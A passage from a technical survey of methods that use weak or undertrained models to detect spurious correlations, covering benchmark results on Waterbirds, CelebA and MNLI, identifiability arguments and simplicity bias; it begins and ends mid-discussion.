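| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test found 70.4% of the bias-conflicting images, and 36.6% of the images it selected were bias-conflicting. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report, about 46% of the images in the error set of Just Train Twice were bias-conflicting, but the set contained only about half of all such images in the training set. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction had changed, and retrained with equal sampling from the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. The procedure used no group labels at any stage.

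This result comes from one run on one dataset with one blur setting, and the choice of perturbation may have helped. A strong blur destroys the details of a bird but keeps the colours of the sea or forest behind it, so it leaves this shortcut intact. If the shortcut were a small token in the corner of an X-ray, blurring might erase it and change the predictions for the wrong examples. If the result holds elsewhere, it weakens the case for undertraining, because a fully trained copy of the strong model would do just as well.

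*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) computes weights with optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The two bias-conflicting groups in Waterbirds received average weights of 6.32 and 10.19, where 1 means no change. The weights also varied sensibly within groups. A waterbird on a mixed background of land and water got a larger weight than one on open water, a difference that a list of misclassified examples would not show.

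Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, combine evidence from several models. They argue that errors and losses mix up shortcuts with wrong labels and ordinary difficulty, and that a pattern which is blurred in one model's features may be clear in another's. Their method, CHORD, starts from a network with ordinary training and works as follows:

1. Several other pretrained networks convert the same examples into features. In each set of features, CHORD marks the examples that lie closer to the average of a different class than to the average of their own.
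2. Back in the strong model's features, it shrinks the differences between the marked examples and the rest of their class.
3. It keeps those marked examples that were also closer to a different class in the strong model's original features, and that move back to their own class after the shrinking. These are the probable bias-conflicting examples.
4. It weights them by the support they get from the different networks, and retrains only the last layer of the strong model.

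Worst-group accuracy reached 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 75.3% on MNLI and 80.5% on CivilComments, without group labels for training or tuning. These results are higher than those of Just Train Twice on all four datasets and those of group DRO on all but MNLI. The CivilComments figure is hard to compare because published results for that dataset cluster around 69% and 80%, which suggests that researchers have defined the groups differently.

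On CelebA, ordinary training scores 47.2%, while CHORD reached 84.3% using the strong model's features alone. Adding six other networks, which had different training objectives and data, raised CHORD's score to 89.1%, but replacing their marks with random ones lowered it to 75.3%. Most of the improvement over ordinary training was therefore available from the strong model itself. CHORD never retrains the strong model's features, so they must already contain enough information about the task.

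Good results on these benchmarks may not carry over to other data. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested debiasing methods on UrbanCars, an image dataset with more than one shortcut. The methods used fixed features from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, and most had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

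## The case that outside information is needed

All of these detectors work from training inputs, labels and the behaviour of models trained on them. Sceptics argue that this is not enough to identify a shortcut. Shortcuts and task features both predict the label in the training data, and their predictions differ only on other data, which the detector has not seen. A detector can therefore work only if it relies on an assumption about which predictive features are shortcuts. If that assumption is wrong, the mistake may not show up in the training data.

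### One dataset, two worlds

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with coloured digits. Each picture shows one of two shapes in one of two colours and has one of two labels. Colour and shape both predict the label imperfectly. For 800 pictures, their probabilities give these counts:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 510 | 90 | 600 |
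| Shape does not match | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 120 | 800 |

Two different situations would produce exactly the same counts. In the first, the label is supposed to record shape, but 25% of the labels are wrong, and colour is a shortcut that matches the label in 85% of the pictures. In the second, the label is supposed to record colour, but 15% of the labels are wrong, and shape is a shortcut that matches the label in 75% of the pictures.

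Suppose a weak model learns colour, the more predictive clue, and misclassifies 120 pictures. If shape is the task, these are the bias-conflicting examples, and a strong model should be trained more heavily on them. Repeating each of them six times makes colour match the label only about half the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time, so the strong model learns shape. If colour is the task, the same 120 pictures are the mislabelled ones. Repeating them still teaches the strong model shape, which is the shortcut in this case.

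A weak model that learns shape flags 200 pictures instead, which helps if colour is the task and does harm if shape is. Any other detector also receives the same inputs and labels in both cases, so it flags the same pictures, apart from random variation. The strong model then learns the same rule in both cases, and that rule relies on the shortcut in at least one of them.

Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each world from MNIST digits and tested on pictures where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. They compared Learning from Failure with two methods that look for features whose link with the label is stable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs environment labels, which record the source or conditions each example came from, and seeks features that support the same classifier in every environment. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) works without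 these labels, instead using an ordinary model's predictions to split the data into two groups that serve as environments.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is the task | Colour is the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the task feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

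Learning from Failure relied mostly on colour in both worlds and EIIL on shape, so each failed in one. IRM did well in both because the environment labels contain the missing information. The training pictures came from two environments of equal size:

| World | Environment | Shape matches | Colour matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the task | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is the task | 2 | 75% | 90% |
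| Colour is the task | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is the task | 2 | 70% | 85% |

The task feature is equally reliable in both environments and the shortcut is not. Pooling the data hides this difference.

Splitting the pooled data by a weak model's success cannot show which feature is stable, because each split appears to confirm the assumption behind it. If the split is by whether colour matches the label, shape matches in 75% of the pictures in both groups (510 of 680 where colour matches and 90 of 120 where it doesn't), so shape looks stable. If the split is by whether shape matches, colour matches in 85% of both groups (510 of 600 and 170 of 200), so colour looks stable.

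### How general the problem is

Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists for any data with a shortcut. A different process, in which part of the shortcut is among the task features, could have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels.

Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) show in *Nuisances via Negativa* that any learning algorithm can do no better than chance when the shortcut's relationship to the label changes. For every algorithm, there is a family of datasets that differ only in this relationship. One predictor would score 90% on all of them, but the algorithm, trained on one, scores no better than 50% on another. The proof constructs two families that share one dataset, such that no model can beat chance on every dataset in both. An algorithm trained on the shared dataset must therefore fail on some dataset in at least one family.

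These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that detectors usually fail. They are about the worst case for each algorithm, and such cases may be rare. The digit example also depends on noisy labels. If shape matched the label in every picture and colour in only 85%, anyone who knew that the labels contained no errors could rule out colour as the task. Many benchmarks are close to this situation, which may partly explain why Learning from Failure did much better on Nam and colleagues' Colored MNIST, although the bias there was also stronger. Knowing that labels are clean is itself outside information, but it is often available.

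### What extra information has to provide

Full environment labels are not always necessary. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an extra variable recorded with each example, such as its date or location. It looks for the split on this variable that makes the strong model's features look least stable, and trains the strong model to keep only features that remain stable. This works under two conditions:

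- Once the task features are known, the extra variable must not help predict the label.
- For every shortcut, some split on the variable must change how the shortcut relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for their method. A split that can depend freely on the label violates the first condition, because it can make any feature look unstable. For example, grouping the digits by whether shape predicts the label correctly makes shape 100% reliable in one group and 0% in the other. EIIL can make such splits because it assigns each training example to a group separately.

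One experiment tested how well models recognised smiling in CelebA photographs, with gender as the shortcut. ZIN received annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Learning from Failure scored 44.4%, and IRM with gender labels scored 75.0%.

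Detectors that use no extra information did better in a second experiment, which involved classifying land cover from satellite data. The training data came from outside Africa and the test data from Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%, Learning from Failure 61.7% and EIIL 64.8%. ZIN scored 66.1% when it used location, but only 62.5% when it used climate. Climate violates the first condition because it helps predict land cover. The detectors' assumptions were apparently good enough for this task.

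Environment labels are not always sufficient either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) define γ, which measures how much the shortcut varies between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the task features. In one of their models, the number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases where exhaustive search would find the task feature from a moderate amount of data but no efficient algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

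### Falsity exposure and label balance

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two necessary conditions for methods that, like EIIL, infer groups and then look for features stable across them. The conditions rest on the same assumption as the product of experts, that shortcut and task features are independent given the label.

Falsity exposure requires every shortcut's relationship with the label to vary across the groups. Formally, for any function h(S) of the shortcut features S, if P(Y | h(S)) is the same in every group, then h(S) must not predict the label Y.

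Groups based on a weak model's errors can violate this condition when there are two shortcuts. Chen and colleagues built a version of MNIST where colour matches the label 90% of the time and the position of a small black patch matches it 70% of the time. A weak model that has to choose between them follows colour. In 1,000 examples, the expected counts are:

| Group | Examples | Colour matches | Patch matches |
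|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model right | 900 | 900 (100%) | 630 (70%) |
| Weak model wrong | 100 | 0 (0%) | 70 (70%) |

The groups reveal that colour is unreliable, but the patch looks as stable across them as a real task feature, so the strong model will use it. Just Train Twice would have the same problem, because repeating the 100 errors nine times would make colour useless for predicting the label but leave the patch 70% accurate.

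The weak model's probabilities contain more information than which of its answers are right. If it has learned both shortcuts, its odds are 21 to 1 when the shortcuts agree and about 4 to 1 in favour of colour when they disagree. A product of experts can use these odds to divide out both shortcuts. SCILL, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses the probabilities to form groups. It keeps splitting the training data by the weak model's prediction until that prediction is no longer clearly related to the label within any group.

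The second condition, label balance, requires the ratio of the labels to be the same in every group. Suppose a weak model predicts contradiction if the hypothesis contains a negation and entailment if it does not, and the counts are:

| Group | Contradictions | Entailments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model right | 200 | 400 | 0.5 |
| Weak model wrong | 300 | 100 | 3 |

Suppose that some genuine evidence about meaning is four times as common in contradictions as in entailments. An example with this evidence has odds of 2 to 1 for contradiction in the upper group and 12 to 1 in the lower group. A method that requires predictions to be stable across groups will reject this evidence, even though it belongs to the task. SCILL avoids this by weighting the examples so that every group has the same label ratio, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in both.

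EIIL's groups satisfy both conditions on the usual two-colour MNIST, where the labels are balanced and the shortcut is equally reliable for both labels. On MNLI, however, they violate label balance, because the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. An older method that forms random clusters of shortcut values is not guaranteed to meet either condition. Another, which clusters examples by how the shortcut predicts the label, violates label balance. Just Train Twice does not need label balance, because it only reweights examples and does not require stable predictions.

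On the MNIST version with two shortcuts, a perfect shape-only model would score 75%. Ordinary training and EIIL both scored 50.6%, and SCILL scored 62.5%. Without the label weights, SCILL fell to 51.0%. On HANS, with a hand-built overlap detector, SCILL scored 69.1%, compared with 65.4% for EIIL. The product of experts had reached 69.2% with the same detector, so meeting both conditions gave no advantage over this simpler method.

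### When counterexamples are missing

Even a correct assumption about the shortcut helps little if almost no training examples conflict with the bias. Sanh and colleagues found this when the digit they planted predicted the label almost perfectly.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, tested the same situation with natural biases. They clustered the examples in each dataset by the features of a fine-tuned language model and treated examples with a minority label in their cluster as bias-conflicting. They removed these examples from the training data and tested only on the bias-conflicting test examples. The remaining training data, which they call a bias-amplified split, contained 79% of MNLI and 82% of the Quora pairs.

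| Training of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT | MNLI, bias-conflicting test | Quora, bias-conflicting test |
|---|---|---|
| Full training data | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Random subset of the same size as the biased one | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Biased subset | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Biased subset, reweighted with an undertrained detector | 50.7% | 33.1% |
| Biased subset, only the examples with the most variable confidence | 51.4% | 32.5% |

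The undertrained detector that Utama and colleagues designed achieved almost nothing here. With the biased subset, accuracy on the usual MNLI test fell only from 90.4% to about 88.4%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailed fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

Reif and Schwartz then put some of the bias-conflicting examples back. Returning 20% of them, about 4% of the original MNLI training set, closed roughly half the gap. Further gains required many more examples, and even returning 70% did not restore the original accuracy. A modest number of counterexamples therefore helps a lot, but a detector can find them only if they are already in the data.

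The experiment is a severe test, since real datasets usually contain some counterexamples. Reif and Schwartz also tried only one weak-model method, and the examples they removed probably include some that are mislabelled or simply difficult. Still, users cannot learn from a detector that an important kind of counterexample is missing.

### Simplicity as outside information

Defenders of weak models can accept all of this, because the assumption that shortcuts are simpler than the task is itself outside information. With it, researchers can choose between the two worlds. If colour is easier to learn than shape, colour is presumed to be the shortcut. Lin and colleagues allow such assumptions and object mainly that researchers often leave them implicit. Puli and colleagues likewise describe Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure as relying on the added knowledge that ordinary training produces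 a biased model.

This information takes very little effort to obtain. It requires an additional model but no annotation, and the same assumption can be tried on any dataset. The two worlds are also not equally likely in practice. People rarely train a deep network to recognise something as simple as colour, and when they do, they know it and can decide not to use a weak model. A user who knows that the task is hard already has some of the information that the theorems require.

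Recent results suggest that it is still useful to assume shortcuts are easy to learn. *Sebra* (2025) uses this assumption to rank training examples by how strongly they show a shortcut. It reports average improvements of 10% on both UrbanCars and CelebA over earlier methods that don't use group labels.

A user may not notice when the assumption fails. *Complexity Matters* (2024) points out that Just Train Twice needs a point in training when the model relies more on the shortcut than on the task, and reports that with complex shortcuts and little data, there may be no clear separation between the two at any point. In such cases, the error set still looks like any other. People who already have group labels for some validation data can catch the problem, but those labels are another source of outside information.

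### Other ways to supply the information

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset in which the shortcut is more or less common. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output s should predict the label y in the training data but relate to it differently in the comparison data. In its basic form, the classifier maximises

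I(y; s) + γ · KL(P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s))

The first term is the mutual information between s and the label, the second measures how much their relationship changes between datasets, and γ is the weight on the second term. In the digit example, suppose colour matches the label in 85% of the training data and 60% of the comparison data, while shape matches in 75% of both. The second term is 0.149 for colour and zero for shape, so a large enough γ makes GIC select colour as the shortcut. In the other world, shape's match rate would change and GIC would select shape.

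GIC can also use unlabelled comparison data, by comparing the inputs' features instead of the labels. How the groups are inferred affects the final accuracy. With the same training method afterwards, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 89.4% with GIC's groups and 80.6% with groups from an ordinary model's errors. On Waterbirds, the figures were 86.3% and 82.1%.

Han and Zou also suggest making comparison data by resampling the training set according to a model's errors. This can be useful in practice, but it adds no information about which world the data came from. If the model relies on colour, resampling according to its errors changes how often colour matches the label, while shape still matches it 75% of the time. GIC will then identify colour as the shortcut in both worlds.

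Puli and colleagues use knowledge of the task to damage the part of the input that carries the meaning, for example by shuffling image patches or short sequences of words, and then train a weak model on what remains. If the model still predicts the label, it must be using something other than the damaged features. A hypothesis-only NLI model is a special case, since removing the premise destroys the relation that the task is about. This approach can distinguish the two worlds because someone who knows that the task is to recognize shape will choose to scramble shape. It is difficult, however, to destroy the task features without also destroying the shortcut.

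People can also supply outside information after a detector has run. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to find groups of examples with high loss and another to reduce the loss on them. The first model uses the errors of weaker models and features from pretrained networks. Annotators who examined its groups recognised patterns that earlier work had not described, such as a link between antonyms and contradiction in MNLI. They could then judge whether a pattern was a shortcut, which high loss alone does not establish.

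Reward models learn to score answers from human preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses differences between annotators to separate the legitimate qualities of an answer from shortcuts. It assumes that every legitimate quality influences all the annotators and that no shortcut influences all of them, so it treats the features that influence everyone as legitimate. A bias that all the annotators share would be mistaken for a legitimate quality.

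Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, rely on what a language model learned before fine-tuning. They assume that the link between the task and the shortcut is unexpected given what the model learned, so the shortcut changes the weights more, and more consistently, than the task does. Under this assumption, they can find the shortcut from the largest component of the change. If the assumption is false, their theorem gives no guarantee, though a user can still inspect the component before deciding to suppress it.

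Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, reject simplicity as too dependent on the task, since it fails when the task on Colored MNIST changes from digits to colours. They replace it with a "strong spurious assumption" about the model's features. In their simplified two-class model, the task feature has strength 1, and the shortcut has strength B and matches the label with probability ρ. Bias-conflicting examples lie closer to the average of the wrong class if

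(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

The shortcut needs to be only about 5% stronger than the task feature when ρ = 0.95, but more than twice as strong when ρ = 0.60. The method can therefore miss weaker biases, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They call this assumption task-independent, but it cannot distinguish the two worlds either, because it uses only inputs and labels. Even when it is wrong, it may do little harm. When they swapped the roles in CelebA, so that gender was the label and hair colour the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4% and average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. An ordinary model already classified gender well, so there was little bias to remove. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to group DRO's 74.5%.

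## Are harmful shortcuts easier to learn than the task?

A weak model can find harmful shortcuts only if they are easier to learn than the task. Researchers can partly test this by building datasets with a known task feature and a known shortcut, then making either one harder to learn.

"Easy" has had three meanings so far. A feature can be easy because it needs few parameters, so a small detector can find it, or because networks learn it early, so an undertrained detector can find it. In a pretrained model, a feature can also be easy because pretraining has already made it prominent in the model's internal representations. A feature that is easy in one sense is often easy in the others, as the colour of a digit is, but not always.

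Parity, the product of a list of bits that are each +1 or −1, is a clear exception. *Complexity Matters* includes a proof that k + 1 hidden units are enough to compute the parity of k bits, so ten bits need only 11 units. But the training time grows exponentially with the number of bits, because any nine of the ten bits give no information about the product. A small network could therefore represent parity, but a large network that stopped training early would not have learned it. Pretraining also changes the order in which features are learned. On Waterbirds, networks that start from random weights fail to learn the birds at all, whereas pretrained networks learn them well.

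### Swapping the shortcut and the task

The simplest way to test the assumption is to keep the data and swap the roles of the two features. Nam and colleagues did this with their coloured digits and corrupted photographs. For the digits, they trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the shortcut, and another to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the two features are not correlated.

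| Task | Shortcut | Unbiased training data | Biased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Colour | Digit | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| Object | Corruption | 80.0% | 22.7% |
| Corruption | Object | 99.6% | 98.3% |

The correlation was equally strong in both directions, but it did serious harm in only one. A second set of corruptions gave almost the same result. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it doesn't. They conclude that a bias is malignant when its shortcut is easier to learn than the task.

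But they had no separate measure of ease. They inferred that colour is easier because the network ended up using it, which makes the conclusion close to true by definition. A harmless bias can still cause trouble for weak-model methods, which would treat colour as the shortcut even when colour is the task.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define ease independently of the outcome. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using only that feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

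In one dataset, each example had one simple, linear feature and 49 complex features with five bands, any one of which could predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. A network trained with 249 complex features and one simple feature behaved the same way, although networks learned the complex features well when the simple one was missing.

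The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while the complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, but only about 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. They had fitted at least 98.4% of the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the linear feature mispredicted instead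 of learning a feature that explained them.

The use of weak models assumes that networks prefer simple features and that the shortcuts in real datasets are simple. These experiments support the first assumption, but Shah and colleagues state the second only as a hypothesis. Their datasets are also an extreme case, because a simple feature is perfectly predictive and the network can classify every training example correctly without learning anything else.

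### Predictive features and available features

How likely a network is to use a feature depends on more than the number of pieces in the boundary. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

They generated data with two linear features. The task feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so at most that often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values by a constant, which doesn't change the information it carries or the shape of the decision boundary. They compared the trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

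When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the amplified one, the shortcut. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced it.

For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derive how the two properties trade off. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of the class averages from the boundary, in standard deviations. A linear network has no preference for the more available feature. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to the shortcut if

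a_shortcut · μ_shortcut > a_task · μ_task

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. In this model, the less accurate shortcut needs only about 24% more amplification to dominate.

In images, the size of an object has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each coloured to indicate the class, and ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. This may help explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts. On Waterbirds, accuracy for birds on misleading backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background.

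A detector that is weak because it is small may miss shortcuts that a deep network overuses. A linear detector weighs two linear features mainly by how predictive they are, so it doesn't share the deep network's tendency to rely on the most available feature. The linear detector that Dagaev and colleagues used on photographs worked because it couldn't learn the task. If the task feature were also linear, the detector would learn it, and the deep network would still overuse the shortcut. An undertrained copy of the deep network should do better in that case, because it has the same tendency.

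Such a copy can miss shortcuts for another reason. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, and that the measure can fail when there are several shortcuts. In a Waterbirds experiment with two shortcuts, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. The measure detected only the faster one, partly because landbirds are so common in the dataset that their majority had become a shortcut.

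### Shortcuts that are almost as hard as the task

The experiments so far compare a very easy feature with a much harder one. *Complexity Matters*, by Qiu, Kuang and Goel, varies the difference in difficulty. Each example is a string of bits. The task is a fixed rule that determines the label from one group of bits. The shortcut is a second rule, applied to a separate group, whose output matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining bits are noise.

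When the shortcut is a parity of four bits and the task is a parity of ten, training has two distinct phases. The network first follows the shortcut almost completely and only later learns the task. In this setting, Just Train Twice finds the bias-conflicting examples.

The second type of rule is a staircase, and it behaves quite differently. For three bits, the label is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ ≥ 0

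and −1 otherwise. The first bit alone already gives the right answer for six of the eight possible inputs, and each further bit improves on it. A network can therefore learn part of a long staircase early, long before it has learned the whole rule. Training time grows only polynomially with the number of bits, so staircases are also much easier to learn than parities of the same length. Qiu and colleagues consider them closer to real data, whose training curves look similar.

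When the shortcut staircase has 10 bits and the task staircase has 14, the network learns parts of both at the same time, and its errors never cleanly separate the bias-conflicting examples from the rest. Qiu and colleagues found the same problem with images. They paired photographs of cats and dogs with photographs of trucks and cars. The task was to classify the animal, and the shortcut was the vehicle, which agreed with the label 95% of the time.

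Each detector's score was the number of bias-conflicting examples it found, divided by the number of examples that were either bias-conflicting or flagged. A perfect detector would score 1, but no checkpoint scored above 0.5 on these two datasets. Retraining on the best set of flagged examples gave worst-group accuracies of 42% for the staircases and 53% for the photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Debiasing lowered performance on a second measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary training scored 0.56 and 0.38 on the two datasets, while no debiasing method scored above 0.28 and 0.15.

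The shortcuts in these datasets were harmful, since networks trained on unbiased versions scored 0.76 and 0.70. So a shortcut can do harm without being much easier than the task, but an early network exposes only shortcuts that are much easier. Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hide this problem because their shortcuts are too simple. They made their own two datasets deliberately difficult, and nobody knows how common such shortcuts are in practice.

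The strength of the correlation, λ, also matters. *Complexity Matters* derives that once a network has learned the shortcut, the gradient that teaches it the task is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. This is consistent with the experiments, where the shortcut made little difference to training time until λ reached about 0.8. Given unlimited data, the network eventually learned the task even at λ = 0.99.

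A weak correlation can also delay the shortcut itself. In the model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a network learns the shortcut first if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and task features and α is the share of bias-aligned examples. When α is 0.95, the shortcut must be 11% stronger than the task feature. When α is 0.6, it must be five times as strong.

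### Do complex shortcuts matter?

Clark and colleagues defend simple detectors by arguing that models are less prone to fit complex biases anyway. The role-swapping experiment and part of *Complexity Matters* support this argument. In one series of experiments, the task was to tell trucks from cars, and the shortcut was a second image. The shortcut did less damage to the final network as it became harder, going from the digits 0 and 1 to the more similar 7 and 9, and then to dresses and coats. But the results with cats and dogs show that a shortcut can still do damage when a detector no longer works.

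Strong pretrained models raise a further difficulty, because the defence depends on which features the strong model learns easily. In 2026, researchers measured this for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model. They fine-tuned it to classify passages as either Spanish with code or English without code, so both the language and the presence of code predicted the label perfectly. When they then tested it on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code, it classified them by language.

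They repeated the test for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as formality, hedging, emotional tone and false statements. They gave each feature a strength, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model will follow one feature over the other when the two features disagree. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths correctly predicted which feature the model would follow 92.4% of the time.

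The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, in which digits replace some letters. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. In a pairing of lying with emotional tone, the fine-tuned model classified a dry passage by its lack of emotion, even though every sentence in it was false.

These results weaken Clark and colleagues' defence in two ways. First, if the task is to recognise lies, almost any other property of the text is an easier feature, and some of those properties are fairly abstract. Second, a pretrained model may already represent abstract properties well. Whether a passage argues for a thesis was one of the strongest features for linear classifiers trained on Qwen's middle layers. A small network without pretraining might never learn to recognise an argument, and so would not reveal a shortcut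 that the strong model learns easily. This last step is an inference, because these experiments did not use a weak detector. A weak detector could not have helped in them, since the training data contained no bias-conflicting examples.

How strongly a model represents a feature also only partly predicts how easily fine-tuning picks it up. The ranking from linear classifiers on the averaged representations correlated only moderately with the one from fine-tuning (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rankings differed most for marks such as a random string inserted once into a passage, which hardly affects the average representation but is easily found by fine-tuning.

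A smaller pretrained model may still be a reasonable guide to which features a larger one will learn easily. Rankings from fine-tuning were similar in other language models, with a correlation of 0.82 between Qwen3-1.7B and a version with about 32 billion parameters. The smaller model is least reliable as a guide when two features are about equally strong. In those cases, training the same model again on the same data sometimes changed which feature it used, and about 40% of the runs ended with a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

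Pretraining can also make a bias harmless by making the task easier. In *Complexity Matters*, image networks pretrained on ImageNet relied little on the shortcut in the paired photographs, whether it was simple or complex, even when the correlation was strong. The task was to tell trucks from cars, and ImageNet contains many of both, so the result may not carry over to tasks that pretraining hasn't covered.

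Clark and colleagues are probably right that a shortcut has to be easy for the strong model to learn before it does much harm. But a much smaller or simpler model may not learn the same shortcut easily.

### Examples that are easy for good reasons

The opposite mistake is to treat a clear case of the task as an example solved by a shortcut. "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is running" whether or not a dataset is biased, and a weak model may well label the pair correctly by comparing the meanings of "asleep" and "running". Reducing the weight of such examples wastes good training data.

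Methods that use a weak model to flag biased examples assume that the strong model would rely on the same shortcut in those examples. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER, using some weak models that saw only part of the input and others that had limited capacity. In about a third to a half of the examples, the weak model's behaviour did not predict the strong model's, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the input. The strong model may have been using the task features in many of those cases, although a different shortcut would produce the same disagreement.

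Difficult examples can mislead in the same way. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple features can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for models than others. A weak model would make more errors on the harder group, and those errors would look like evidence of a bias. Giving that group more weight might still help it, even though the weak model had not found a shortcut.

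*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Fazla and Hashemi, approaches the problem through difficulty scores, which researchers use to choose small, informative subsets of a training set. A common one, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct label early in training. When Fazla and Hashemi removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds images, the EL2N scores changed considerably, so an ordinary bird could count as difficult because of its background. They argue that any score that rises with the loss has this flaw if the network learns the shortcut first.

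They therefore compute one difficulty score for the shortcut and another for the task:

1. They train a first network and, after each epoch, give every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An example with almost no loss has a weight near 1, and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. The network concentrates more and more on what it already finds easy, which should be the shortcut.
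2. They freeze this network and train a second one in a product of experts with it.
3. Each example's shortcut difficulty is its average loss under the first network over all epochs, and its task difficulty is its average loss under the second.

This approach can distinguish an ordinary bird on its usual background from a barely visible one on the same background, whereas a single weak model might confidently classify both correctly. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest task difficulty, the scores closely matched those from a network trained on the birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.918).

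Fazla and Hashemi then trained ordinary classifiers on just 10% of each dataset. When selecting images with their own scores, they first took those without a strong shortcut, then filled the remaining places according to task difficulty. The table gives worst-group accuracy on a coloured version of MNIST, Waterbirds, and two photographic datasets, MetaShift and UrbanCars.

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
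|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with classes balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
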